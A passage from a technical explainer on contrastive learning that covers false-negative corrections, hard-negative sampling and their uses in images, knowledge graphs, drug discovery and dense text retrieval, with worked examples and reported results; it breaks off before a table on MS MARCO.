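Chuang and colleagues showed how to estimate the effect of true negatives without identifying them. They call the method debiasing, a word other papers use for removing unwanted attributes. For a given anchor, let $p^{+}$ be the distribution of samples from its class and $p^{-}$ the distribution of all others. A random sample comes from the mixture

$$p=\tau^{+}p^{+}+\tau^{-}p^{-},\qquad \tau^{-}=1-\tau^{+}$$

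Solving for the distribution of true negatives gives

$$p^{-}=\frac{p-\tau^{+}p^{+}}{\tau^{-}}$$

The loss needs only the average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over true negatives, where $s$ is the similarity to the anchor. By the same equation, this average is

$$E_{p^{-}}\big[e^{s/\tau}\big]=\frac{1}{\tau^{-}}\Big(E_{p}\big[e^{s/\tau}\big]-\tau^{+}E_{p^{+}}\big[e^{s/\tau}\big]\Big)$$

Ordinary random negatives provide an estimate of the first term on the right. The second requires samples from the anchor's class, and the method uses the positive for that. Because both estimates are noisy, the difference can come out too small or even negative. A similarity can't be lower than -1, so the true average can't be below $e^{-1/\tau}$, and the method uses this value as a floor. With one positive and $N$ negatives, the whole calculation is short:

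```
pos  = exp(s_pos / temperature)
neg  = sum(exp(s_neg / temperature))
est  = (neg - N * tau_plus * pos) / (1 - tau_plus)
est  = max(est, N * exp(-1 / temperature))
loss = log(1 + est / pos)
```

In the dog example at temperature 1, the exponential is 2.46 for the positive and 2.23 for the second dog, and the exponentials of the four negatives add up to 5.24. One of the four, the second dog, is a false negative, so $\tau^{+}$ should be 0.25. The corrected total is (5.24 - 4 × 0.25 × 2.46)/0.75, or 3.70. The last row of the table shows the result of identifying the second dog and replacing its exponential with the average of the other three.

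| Version | Total for the negatives | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 5.24 | 1.14 |
| Corrected with $\tau^{+}=0.25$ | 3.70 | 0.92 |
| Second dog replaced by the average of the others | 4.01 | 0.97 |

The correction subtracts slightly too much because it uses the exponential of the positive's similarity to the anchor, and the positive is closer to the anchor than the second dog is. This error will be common because two versions of one photo usually resemble each other more than two photos of the same class do.

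The corrected loss is close to the ideal one, but it affects training differently. In its gradient, the push on each negative is still proportional to that negative's exponential, so the second dog still gets twice the push of the bicycle. In this example, the correction also strengthens every force by 67%, raising the push on the second dog from 0.29 to 0.48 and the pull on the positive from 0.68 to 1.13.

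With one positive, the correction changes how much weight each anchor gets in training but not how its push is divided among the negatives. Anchors whose positive is already much more similar to them than the negatives are gain the most weight, until the floor applies. In the theory, the subtracted term averages over the anchor's whole class, so if the anchor is a dog, the term would pull other dogs toward it and offset the push on them. The practical version uses another crop of the same photo, so the extra pull goes to that crop instead.

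When the floor applies, the estimate is a constant, so the negatives are not pushed away. This happens in the dog example at temperature 0.1, where the amount to subtract is 8,103 and the negatives add up to 2,985. Ignoring the second dog is right, and the other three negatives are so easy that little is lost. But if the nearest negative were a wolf with the same similarity of 0.8, the formula would ignore it too, because it uses only the similarities and the expected number of false negatives. Even when $\tau^{+}$ is exactly right, 32% of random sets of four contain no false negatives.

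### How much the correction helps

Chuang and colleagues tested their correction for false negatives with SimCLR at a temperature of 0.5. It raised accuracy on STL-10 by up to 4.26 percentage points without extra data. Using several augmented versions of each image as positives raised accuracy further and beat ordinary SimCLR trained for 50% longer, although the extra versions might have helped without the correction too.

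The gain was smaller with more classes, as the theory predicts. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 73.58% to 74.6% with $\tau^{+}$ at its true value of 0.01, and to 73.86% with 0.005. In a text model that used neighbouring sentences as positives, setting $\tau^{+}$ to 0.01 improved results on four of six classification tasks, including product reviews (from 81.3% to 82.9%), but slightly worsened them on film reviews (76.8% to 76.2%) and question types (89.8% to 89.1%).

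They also tested the correction on six simulated control tasks, where an agent learns from images. The best setting differed by task. A $\tau^{+}$ of 0.1 raised the score for spinning an object with a finger from 310 to 364 but lowered the score for walking from 623 to 594. The standard deviations between runs were often as large as the differences in score.

A later experiment casts some doubt on the benefit of the correction for balanced data. In *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained SimCLR on versions of CIFAR-10 in which five of the ten classes had fewer photos. When the classes were nearly equal in size, the corrected and uncorrected losses gave similar accuracy. They used a smaller network and fewer negatives than Chuang and colleagues, which may explain why their result differs.

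Choosing $\tau^{+}$ is difficult because the right value depends on which classes matter. CIFAR-100 has 100 narrow classes and 20 broad ones, so the right value is 0.01 for the narrow classes and 0.05 for the broad ones. Nobody can tell from the photos alone which set a later task will use. People can try several values and keep the one with the best classification accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires labels.

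If $\tau^{+}$ is set too low, some of the effect of false negatives remains. If it is too high, the method also subtracts the effect of true negatives. Setting $\tau^{+}$ to 0.5 in the dog example would bring the estimate down to the floor even at temperature 1, and the anchor would no longer push any negative away. Using a single value assumes that all classes are equally common. When they are not, the correction is too strong for rare classes and too weak for common ones, though Chuang and colleagues still found gains on such data. A later method combines the correction with harder negatives, which makes a good estimate of $\tau^{+}$ more important.

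### Finding the false negatives

Huynh and colleagues tried to identify individual false negatives instead. Comparing a negative only with the anchor can fail, because a crop of one dog's face may look unlike a crop of another dog's back. Their method therefore makes more comparisons:

1. Make several extra versions of the anchor's photo, usually eight.
2. Compute the similarity between each negative and each of these versions, and keep the highest.
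3. Mark the few negatives with the highest scores as likely false negatives.
4. Either remove them from the loss, or treat them as additional positives.

This method identified false negatives with about 40% accuracy on ImageNet, where random guesses would be right about 0.1% of the time. After 100 passes through the data, ordinary SimCLR scored 66.41%. Removing eight suspected false negatives per anchor raised this to 67.43%, and treating four as positives raised it to 68.16%. With 1,000 classes and 8,190 negatives, each anchor should have about eight false negatives, so removing eight matches the expected number. But choosing the number this way requires the same knowledge as choosing $\tau^{+}$.

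Treating suspected false negatives as positives gave a larger gain than removing them, but it was much more sensitive to mistakes. Without the extra versions of the photo, it did worse than ordinary SimCLR, while removal still helped. If the anchor is a dog, wrongly removing a wolf loses one useful negative out of thousands, whereas wrongly treating the wolf as a positive trains the model to pull wolves and dogs together.

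*Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning* (2021) found instead that removing false negatives was more stable than using them as positives. It clusters the representations and treats negatives from the anchor's cluster as false. The two findings are compatible if clustering is less accurate at identifying false negatives than picking a short list of the most similar photos, but this is hard to check because the detection methods differ.

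Like nearest-neighbour positives, both approaches depend on what the encoder has already learned. Early in training, the encoder doesn't yet group samples by class. Later, the most similar negatives include the difficult true negatives from which it could learn the most. If the encoder relies on background, the method may also remove photos with the same background, which conditional sampling deliberately adds as negatives.

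### A different correction for each sample

On chest X-rays, a single value of $\tau^{+}$ is bound to be wrong for many samples. An enlarged heart is common, and a collapsed lung at the top left is rare. Wang and colleagues, who trained encoders to match 234,073 X-rays with sentences from their reports, therefore estimated a separate value for each sentence. They had a language model estimate the probability of the sentence, $p_{\text{LM}}(x)$, and set

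$$\tau^{+}(x)=a\,p_{\text{LM}}(x)^{k}$$

with $a=0.2$ and $k=0.35$, which they chose by trying different combinations. A common sentence gets a strong correction and an unusual one hardly any.

The encoders were tested on recognising five common findings and on matching image regions with the sentences that describe them. The classification score in the table is the probability that the model ranks a random image with the finding above a random one without it. The other column gives the median rank of the correct match, so lower is better.

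| Correction | Classification score | Position of the correct match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 115 |
| Remove negatives with similar text | 0.84 | 112 |
| $\tau^{+}=0.05$ for every sample | 0.80 | 104 |
| $\tau^{+}=0.1$ for every sample | 0.85 | 111 |
| Separate $\tau^{+}$ for each sentence | 0.86 | 104 |

When all samples shared one value, raising it improved the recognition of common findings but made matching worse, since matching depends on rare descriptions. Separate values did as well on each task as the better shared value. Removing negatives with similar text helped classification but hardly helped matching. Wang and colleagues suspect that false negatives are harder to identify when the classes are narrow.

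They also proved a bound on the error in the corrected loss. Besides terms that shrink with more samples, it contains a term proportional to the average of

$$\left|\frac{1}{1-\tau^{+}(x)}-\frac{1}{1-\rho(x)}\right|$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the true probability of the sample's class. Suppose $\tau^{+}$ is 0.1 for every sample. This difference is 0.10 for a finding present in 1% of cases and 0.22 for one present in 25%, so in this example the larger error is for the common class.

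The method assumes that a sentence's probability reflects how common its meaning is, which is only roughly true. "Heart is enlarged" and "Cardiomegaly" mean the same thing, but a language model can give them different probabilities. Wang and colleagues couldn't verify the assumption, because that would require a definite list of classes and labels for them. It is also unclear how to apply the method to images without text. Document search has a related problem, because the number of relevant but unlabelled passages varies from query to query.

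### Softer targets

Another way to allow for false negatives is to stop demanding that the model be certain. Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, show that many learning methods, including InfoNCE, compare two probability distributions over samples. The target distribution gives the positive a probability of 1 and the negatives 0. The other consists of the shares that the model computes with the softmax. Chuang and colleagues' correction changes the softmax, and its output is then no longer a real probability distribution. I-Con changes the target instead:

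$$\tilde p(j\mid i)=(1-\alpha)\,p(j\mid i)+\frac{\alpha}{N}$$

Here $i$ is the anchor, $j$ is a candidate, and $N$ is the number of candidates. Every candidate now gets a small part of the target probability, in case it belongs with the anchor.

If $\alpha$ is 0.25 in the dog example, the target is 0.80 for the positive and 0.05 for each negative. Training pushes a negative away in proportion to its share minus its target, so at temperature 1 the push falls from 0.29 to 0.24 for the second dog and from 0.12 to 0.07 for the ship. Once a negative's share drops below 0.05, training pulls it back. This limits how far false negatives can move away, but it also limits true negatives. At temperature 0.1, training would pull the bicycle, the teapot and the ship towards the dog.

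Alshammari and colleagues report gains of 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 2 points on STL-10 with linear probes. In most of their experiments, they instead cluster ImageNet photos without labels, using features from a pretrained encoder. Softer targets raised clustering accuracy by 0.7 to 1.8 points, depending on the encoder. They compare the method to label smoothing, a standard way of making classifiers less overconfident, so part of the gain may be unrelated to false negatives.

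This method avoids estimating $\tau^{+}$ but requires choosing $\alpha$, and the best value was usually between 0.6 and 0.8. A rough calculation gives a similar number. A batch of 4,096 ImageNet photos contains about four other photos of the anchor's class. A target that treated these four and the positive equally would give the four 80% of the weight, and without labels that 80% has to be spread over the whole batch. If this explanation is right, the best $\alpha$ depends on the batch size as well as the number of classes.

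A second version spreads the target over the anchor's nearest neighbours, and then over their neighbours. Like turning suspected false negatives into positives, this works only if the neighbours really belong together. Going one or two steps beyond the nearest neighbours helped, but a third step did not improve any of the three encoders further.

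## What do hard negatives change in the learned features?

False negatives tend to be among the samples closest to the anchor, but so are the true negatives that an encoder can learn most from. In InfoNCE, training pushes each negative away in proportion to the exponential of its similarity divided by the temperature. For two negatives with similarities $s_1$ and $s_2$, the ratio of the two pushes is therefore

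$$\exp\left(\frac{s_1-s_2}{\tau}\right)$$

In the dog example, the second dog has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor and the bicycle 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the loss pushes the one dog away from the anchor about as strongly as four bicycles combined. At 0.1, it pushes the dog away about as strongly as 1,100 bicycles combined. Hard negatives thus dominate training when the temperature is low, even if easy ones greatly outnumber them.

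### Semi-hard triplets

Researchers were choosing hard negatives before InfoNCE existed. One example is FaceNet, the face-recognition system trained on triplets. If $d$ is the distance between two representations and $m$ is the required margin, the loss for one triplet is

$$\max\big(0,\;d(x,x^+)^2-d(x,x^-)^2+m\big)$$

The triplet loss is zero once the negative is far enough away, so easy triplets don't change the encoder. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2s$. In the dog example, it is 0.2 for the positive, 0.4 for the second dog and 1.8 for the bicycle. With a margin of 0.3, only negatives with a squared distance below 0.5 produce any loss, so only the second dog contributes.

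Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, credit FaceNet with observing that some negatives are too hard. Mislabelled photos, for example, are often among the hardest. FaceNet therefore used semi-hard negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is but still within the margin. The second dog would count as semi-hard, with a squared distance between 0.2 and 0.5.

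FaceNet had labels showing which photos were of different people, but without labels, the distances alone don't show that the second dog is a false negative.

### Temperature as a way of choosing negatives

InfoNCE has no margin, but a low temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.1, nearly all the push on negatives falls on the second dog. Wang and Liu proved that lowering the temperature concentrates the push on fewer negatives, unless all of them are equally similar to the anchor.

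They also tested how much this concentration matters. One version of the loss pushed all negatives equally, as happens in the limit of very high temperature. Another pushed equally on only the 4,095 negatives nearest to each anchor, about 8% of the training images in the CIFAR datasets. The table gives linear probe accuracy in percent. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

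| Dataset | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 | Equal push on all | Equal push on nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.75 | 83.27 | 82.21 | 74.83 | 84.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.82 | 56.44 | 48.33 | 39.31 | 55.71 |
| SVHN | 92.55 | 95.47 | 92.07 | 70.83 | 94.99 |
| ImageNet-100 | 71.53 | 75.10 | 63.57 | 48.09 | 74.31 |

A simpler loss that pushes all negatives away equally gave the worst results on every dataset. Making it ignore distant negatives recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it beat InfoNCE. InfoNCE's advantage over the simpler loss therefore comes mostly from its emphasis on near negatives, which a distance cut-off can also provide.

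The low accuracy at 0.07 shows that this emphasis can go too far. On CIFAR-100, the average similarity between images of the same class was 0.34 at a temperature of 1, 0.27 at 0.3 and 0.10 at 0.07. Wang and Liu attribute the drop in accuracy to related images being pushed apart. They also found that positives were less similar to their anchors at low temperatures. A negative that resembles the anchor may also resemble the positive, which is an augmented version of the anchor, so pushing the negative away can make it harder to pull the positive closer.

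However, average similarity within a class predicts accuracy poorly. The model with the best CIFAR-10 result in the table had a within-class similarity of only 0.03. Training with only the nearest negatives spread all the images more evenly, so similarity between classes fell too.

*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) argues that no fixed temperature can both spread representations evenly and tolerate false negatives, so it adapts the temperature during training.

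### Sampling by similarity

Robinson and colleagues separated the choice of negatives from the temperature. If $p(y)$ is the distribution of random samples and $s(x,y)$ is the similarity between anchor and candidate, they draw negatives from

$$q_\beta(y)\;\propto\;e^{\beta s(x,y)}\,p(y)$$

restricted to samples of other classes. The number $\beta$ sets the hardness. At zero, all negatives are equally likely, and larger values favour those near the anchor.

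Drawing from this distribution directly would mean rebuilding every batch as the encoder changes. Robinson and colleagues instead keep the random batch and give each of its $N$ negatives a weight:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{\beta s_j}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}e^{\beta s_k}}$$

The loss then uses the sum of $w_j\,e^{s_j/\tau}$ in place of the sum of $e^{s_j/\tau}$. This takes two extra lines of code and almost no extra computation, because the batch and its similarities stay the same. The weights average 1, so they only shift emphasis from one negative to another.

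The table below shows the results of applying them to the dog example at temperature 1. The push in the last column is calculated with the weights held constant.

| β | Sampling weight on the second dog | Its share of the push on negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 43% |
| 1 | 43% | 62% |
| 2 | 62% | 78% |
| 5 | 94% | 97% |

(Robinson and colleagues build the temperature into the length of their vectors, so their values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable with these.)

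The push on a negative is now proportional to $e^{(\beta+1/\tau)s}$, so it is divided among the negatives as it would be at a temperature of $1/(\beta+1/\tau)$. This temperature is 1/6 when $\beta=5$ and $\tau=1$. The positive still enters the loss at the original temperature, which is the main difference from lowering $\tau$.

The density-ratio formula suggests that this shouldn't change which features an ideal encoder learns. Substituting $q_\beta$ for the distribution of negatives, still treating the weights as constants and leaving aside the restriction to other classes, gives

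$$s(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta+1/\tau}\left(\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}+c(x)\right)$$

In the formula, making negatives harder only divides every similarity by a larger number, so a match on source and a match on content would shrink by the same factor. Any change in the learned features must therefore come from factors the formula leaves out, such as limited batches, restricted encoders and imperfect training.

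With limited batches, harder negatives can make the encoder learn features beyond the one it already relies on, as in the experiments on colour, shape and texture. But reweighting can't supply negatives that the batch lacks. In the content-and-source example, a batch of 255 random negatives has only a 2.5% chance of containing one from the anchor's source. Without one, if the encoder represents only the source, all the negatives are equally dissimilar to the anchor. Their weights are then all 1, so reweighting has no effect, however large $\beta$ is.

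### The cost of false negatives

At $\beta=5$, the second dog gets 94% of the sampling weight, although it is the only false negative and should get none. Robinson and colleagues therefore combine the weights with the earlier correction, which subtracts the expected contribution of false negatives from the loss.

The correction is much too weak in this case. The weighted total for the four negatives is 8.63, and the correction, using the true class probability of 0.25, lowers it only to 8.23. Leaving out the second dog and reweighting the other three would give 4.14. The correction is still based on a quarter of the weighted negatives being false, but reweighting has raised that share to 94%. More generally, the share rises with $\beta$ whenever samples of the anchor's class are closer to the anchor than other samples are.

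In experiments, increasing $\beta$ improved accuracy up to a point and then reduced it. When Robinson and colleagues used class labels to choose the positives, but still chose negatives without labels, accuracy kept rising with $\beta$ until it levelled off. They attribute this to a better correction for false negatives, whose effect the method estimates from the positives. But these positives also pull members of a class together directly, which could offset the push on false negatives without any correction.

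Robinson and colleagues also tried lowering $\beta$ gradually to zero during training. This made the result less sensitive to the starting value but had little effect on the best accuracy.

### The limit of maximum hardness

As $\beta$ grows without bound, only the true negative nearest to each anchor matters. Robinson and colleagues worked out the best encoder for this limit, assuming unlimited negatives and positives drawn from the anchor's whole class. It maps each class $c$ to a single point $v_c$ on the sphere, and the points solve

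$$\max_{\{v_c\}}\;\sum_c \rho(c)\,\min_{c'\neq c}\lVert v_c-v_{c'}\rVert^2$$

where $\rho(c)$ is the frequency of the class. In other words, each class should be as far as possible from its nearest neighbour. With equally common classes, this is a version of a problem that the botanist Pieter Tammes studied in 1930 while investigating the openings on pollen grains.

They also proved that when an encoder's loss is close to the minimum, a simple nearest-point classifier can identify the class with few errors. The guarantee covers only the classes used to define true negatives and combinations of those classes. An encoder that reached the minimum would discard every difference within a class, as in class collapse.

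Wang and Liu's zero-temperature loss also depends only on the nearest negative, but their model learned nothing. One difference is that their nearest negative can be a false negative. Another is that their loss is zero whenever no negative is closer than the positive, so an encoder can minimize it by giving every image the same representation.

### What the experiments found

Robinson and colleagues trained SimCLR with moderately hard negatives. With 510 negatives per anchor, this raised linear probe accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on STL-10 and 3 points on CIFAR-100. The gains over the best results from the false-negative correction alone were 3.2 and 1.9 points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy was 53.4% with SimCLR, 53.7% with the correction, and 57.0% with both the correction and harder negatives.

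On CIFAR-10, reweighting gave a small gain when there were few negatives, but the gain disappeared as their number grew. With MoCo's queue of 65,536 negatives, reweighting raised accuracy only from 88.08% to 88.47%. Larger sets already contain more negatives close to each anchor, so reweighting may help less.

On STL-10, hard negatives without the correction and the correction without hard negatives gave similar accuracy, and both beat SimCLR. Using both gave the highest accuracy, so the correction helps even though it underestimates the number of false negatives at high $\beta$.

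Hard negatives and the correction also made the features of images from different classes much less similar than SimCLR did. Features within a class became less similar too, but the same-class and different-class similarities overlapped less, so classes were easier to separate. At a very high $\beta$ on CIFAR-100, all similarities rose and the overlap increased again.

The new method also trained faster. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, it took 60 passes through STL-10 and 125 through CIFAR-100 to match the accuracy SimCLR reached after 400.

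Results for text were mixed. In the model that used neighbouring sentences as positives, harder negatives raised accuracy from 81.3% to 83.6% on product reviews and from 76.8% to 77.4% on film reviews, but lowered it from 89.8% to 88.7% on question types. These runs didn't use the correction because combining it with hard sampling made training numerically unstable.

### Skipping the nearest negatives or making new ones

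Ring sampling applies the semi-hard idea to contrastive learning without labels. It draws negatives from a middle band of similarity, leaving out the most distant because the model learns little from them and the nearest because they may be false negatives. In the dog example, a band from 0 to 0.7 would keep the bicycle and the teapot and exclude the second dog. It would also exclude a wolf with a similarity of 0.8, even though the wolf is a useful hard negative. The method's main drawback is that it can't tell useful hard negatives from false ones by distance alone.

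When a batch has too few hard negatives, training can also create them from existing representations. MoCHi, short for "mixing of contrastive hard negatives", averages pairs of the negatives nearest to the anchor and rescales the result to length 1. It also mixes some negatives with the anchor itself. SynCo extends the idea with other changes, such as adding noise.

Averaging two negatives and rescaling the result to unit length can produce a harder negative than either original. Suppose two negatives each have a similarity of 0.6 to the anchor and 0.36 to each other. Their average has a length of 0.82, so after rescaling its similarity to the anchor is 0.6/0.82, or 0.73. Creating this negative requires no extra images or passes through the encoder.

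If both of the combined negatives are false negatives, however, the mixture is also a false negative, and it is closer to the anchor than either of them. A mixture may also correspond to no possible image. Pushing it away still affects the encoder, because the anchor moves in response, but it is harder to say which visible feature the encoder learns.

### How classes are arranged

Hard negatives can also affect how many dimensions the encoder uses. *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a supervised loss in which positives always share the anchor's class and negatives never do.

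For $C$ equally common classes, they proved that the best encoder maps each class to one point and gives any two classes a similarity of $-1/(C-1)$. This is the regular arrangement described earlier for individual samples, with one corner per class. With ten classes, any two have a similarity of $-1/9$, and the arrangement needs at least nine dimensions. Researchers call it neural collapse because all differences within a class disappear.

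Harder negatives don't change this optimum. For any encoder, giving more weight to similar negatives never lowers the average loss, because the loss also increases with similarity. In the ideal arrangement, all negatives are equally similar to the anchor, so the weighted and unweighted losses are equal. Both therefore have the same minimum.

Hard negatives affect whether training reaches the ideal arrangement of class averages. Starting from random weights, ordinary training with the Adam optimiser produced class averages that occupied only a few dimensions. This is called dimensional collapse, and it leaves some classes closer together than necessary. With suitably hard negatives, training reached the ideal arrangement, but only when representations were limited to length 1. Jiang and colleagues found similar behaviour on one artificial and three real datasets, with several batch sizes and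 two ways of weighting hard negatives.

This is likely because the classes closest to each other gain most from an unused dimension. If many other classes are already far away, the ordinary loss gives the close pair relatively little weight, and hard sampling gives it more.

The baseline used a temperature of 1, so it lacked the emphasis on hard negatives that a low temperature provides. The experiments don't show that a typical system with a temperature of 0.1 would lose the same dimensions. The outcome also depends on the starting point and the optimiser. Jiang and colleagues found that unsupervised training could avoid the collapse from a suitable starting point, and they cite work in which a different optimiser reached the ideal arrangement for the supervised loss.

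Without labels, some negatives come from the anchor's class. Giving more weight to negatives that resemble the anchor can therefore also change which arrangement of embeddings minimises the loss.

### Missing facts in knowledge graphs

Knowledge graphs store facts as triples, such as (Marie Curie, field of work, physics). To make a negative, a training program usually replaces one entity and checks only that the new triple isn't in the graph. Because these graphs are incomplete, some of the negatives are true.

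*How Many and How Much?* (Moon and Ko, 2026) studies how to weight such negatives and how many to use. The anchor is an incomplete triple, and the loss is computed separately for each possible answer instead of with InfoNCE. An established method weights each negative in proportion to the exponential of its score, much as Robinson and colleagues do.

The method that Moon and Ko propose, RADAR, adds a way to reduce false negatives. If every true fact has the same chance of being recorded, an anchor with many known answers should also have many missing ones. RADAR therefore gives it fewer negatives:

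$$N(x)=\max\left\{1,\left\lfloor N_{\max}\left(\frac{d_{\min}}{d(x)}\right)^{\gamma}\right\rfloor\right\}$$

Here $d(x)$ is the number of known answers, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest such number in the graph, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With a maximum of 256 negatives, a minimum of one known answer and $\gamma=0.5$, an anchor with 16 known answers gets 64 negatives.

The table gives results for RotatE, one of the four models tested. The score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, averaged and shown as a percentage.

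| Knowledge graph | Equal weights, fixed number | Hardness weights, fixed number | Equal weights, adjusted number | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k237 | 29.5 | 33.6 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| WN18RR | 47.5 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 49.0 |
| YAGO3-10 | 44.7 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 50.8 |

As on STL-10, combining the two changes worked best. Hardness alone accounted for most of the gain on YAGO3-10 but very little on WN18RR. RADAR also refines the weights, so the last column isn't a pure combination of the previous two.

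RADAR addresses a limitation of using the same $\beta$ for every anchor. If all of an anchor's negatives have similar scores, their weights are almost equal, even when a few score slightly higher than the rest. It increases the contrast between weights when the high scores are concentrated among a few negatives.

*AdNGCL* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the hardness of negatives during training on graphs, such as networks of scientific papers linked by citations. It divides each anchor's 256 candidate negatives into equal groups of easy, intermediate and hard ones. Training starts with 5% of each group and adds more from a group when its loss signal stops falling. The method also tries to replace candidates that look closer to the anchor than its positive does. It had the highest average score on eight of ten datasets, beating the next best method by at most 1.30 percentage points.

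### Molecules that drift together

In drug discovery, an encoder can learn to match a pocket on a protein's surface with molecules that bind to it. Random negatives often differ from the true molecule in basic properties, so the encoder may ignore the details of binding. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BindCLIP*, therefore look for hard negatives outside the batch:

1. Use a pretrained molecular encoder to find the true molecule's nearest neighbours among a million others.
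2. Simulate how each neighbour would fit into the pocket, and discard those with a better score than the true molecule.
3. Keep the nearest remaining molecules as extra negatives for every pocket in the batch.

The second step provides evidence about false negatives that doesn't depend on the encoder that is being trained. The check is imperfect because a molecule can bind less well than the known one and still bind.

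Every pocket pushed the extra negatives away, and no positive pair pulled them back, so their representations gathered in one remote region. They were no longer hard, because the encoder could reject them without comparing details. The extra maze positions in the earlier planning experiments had the same problem.

Qiao and colleagues fixed this with a second loss on the molecules. For each true molecule, it takes the most similar of its hard negatives, with similarity $s^{\text{hard}}$, and the average similarity $\bar{s}$ to the other true molecules in the batch. The penalty is

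$$\max(0,\;\bar{s}-s^{\text{hard}}+\delta)$$

which is zero only if the hard negative is closer than an average molecule by at least $\delta$. This keeps at least one hard negative near the molecule it resembles, while the contrastive loss still pushes it away from the pocket.

They measured the effect on LIT-PCBA, a collection of molecules tested against 15 proteins. The ranking score in the table is the probability, in percent, of placing a random active molecule above a random inactive one. The early score, BEDROC, gives most weight to the top of the list, which matters most when a laboratory can test only a few candidates. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations.

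| Training | Ranking score | Early score |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 55.45 ± 1.31 | 6.41 ± 0.87 |
| With a task of predicting how molecules bind | 56.71 ± 1.10 | 6.85 ± 0.41 |
| Binding task and extra random negatives | 58.91 ± 0.89 | 7.21 ± 0.53 |
| Binding task and extra hard negatives | 59.15 ± 1.26 | 7.88 ± 0.25 |

Extra random negatives improved the overall ranking almost as much as hard negatives did, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. Hard negatives had a clearer advantage in the early score. That fits their purpose, since the top of the list contains the molecules that the encoder represents most similarly.

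### When hard negatives help

These results support using hard negatives when the encoder already rejects random ones easily and independent evidence shows that the hard ones are true negatives. Labels provide this evidence in face recognition, and simulated binding provides some of it for molecules. Without such evidence, moderately hard negatives are safer, and how hard they should be depends on the temperature and the number of negatives already in use.

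The number of classes only roughly predicts how much hard negatives help. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both have ten test classes, but hard negatives hardly helped on CIFAR-10 and produced their largest gain on STL-10. STL-10's unlabelled training photos also include animals and vehicles outside the ten classes, so the nearest negatives may be false negatives less often than one would expect with ten classes.

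## How do text retrieval models find hard negatives that are not false ones?

In dense retrieval, a search system computes one vector for the query and one for every passage, then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. The passage vectors don't depend on the query, so the system can compute them in advance. Dense retrieval can also match different words with similar meanings. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a passage about the "villain Sauron" that answers a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings. A keyword search could easily miss that passage.

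In training, the query is the anchor, a passage that answers it is the positive, and other passages are negatives. Hard negatives that are not false ones are difficult to find because people have labelled only a few of the relevant passages. MS MARCO, a widely used set of Bing queries, has 8.8 million passages but an average of 1.1 labelled positives per query.

### Topic and answer

For the MS MARCO query "how many kilohertz in a megahertz", the in-batch negatives are passages that answer unrelated queries, perhaps about glaucoma or the Pledge of Allegiance. The encoder only needs to represent the topic to reject them. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* describes random negatives as teaching coarse separation by topic, and *Learning Diverse Document Representations with Deep Query Interactions for Dense Retrieval* (2022) makes the same point about in-batch negatives.

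A passage about processor speeds in megahertz is more useful as a negative. It shares the query's topic but doesn't give the conversion, so the encoder has to represent the conversion as well as the topic. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) describes a model that goes further by using other phrases from the positive passage as negatives, which is the text equivalent of taking negatives from the same recording.

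Random sampling rarely finds such passages. Suppose 100 of the 8.8 million passages are hard negatives for a query. Only about one in 700 batches of 127 random negatives would include any of them. Even with 4,095 negatives, the chance would be below 5%.

### Keyword matches

Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), by Karpukhin and colleagues, finds hard negatives with BM25, a standard keyword search formula. For each question, it takes a highly ranked passage that doesn't contain the answer. That passage also serves as a negative for the other questions in the batch. The table shows how often the answer appeared in the first 5 or 100 results on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with answers in Wikipedia.

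| Negatives for each question | First 5 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 random | 47.0% | 77.8% |
| 7 from BM25 | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| 7 in-batch | 51.1% | 80.8% |
| 127 in-batch | 55.8% | 83.1% |
| 31 in-batch and 32 from BM25 | 65.0% | 84.4% |
| 127 in-batch and 128 from BM25 | 65.8% | 84.9% |

Adding one BM25 passage per question as a negative to a batch of 32 improved retrieval much more than quadrupling the batch size. Most of the gain was in the first 5 results, where the system must choose between passages on the same topic. Training with BM25 negatives alone gave better results than random negatives in the first 5 but worse in the first 100, so the encoder also needs easy negatives to learn which passages are completely irrelevant.

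DPR avoids some false negatives by excluding passages that contain the answer, but this only works for questions with short, definite answers. The benefit of BM25 negatives may also depend on the starting model. Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues (2024) found in *NV-Retriever* that BM25 negatives gave worse results than random ones. Their encoder had already been trained contrastively on text pairs, whereas DPR started from BERT, a general language model.

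### Searching with the model being trained

BM25 finds passages that confuse a keyword search, which are not necessarily those that confuse the encoder. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, therefore used the encoder itself to find negatives. Their method, ANCE, works as follows:

1. Encode the whole collection with a recent copy of the encoder.
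2. Retrieve the 200 closest passages for each training query, leaving out labelled positives.
3. Train with one of these passages, chosen at random, as the negative.
4. Repeat the search with a newer copy of the encoder every 10,000 batches.

In-batch training negatives had no overlap with the 100 highest-scoring negatives for test queries. The overlap was 15% for BM25 negatives, and for ANCE negatives it started at 63% and rose to 100%.

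The next table gives results on MS MARCO, measured by MRR@10. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none appears in the first ten. MRR@10 is the average of these scores over all queries.

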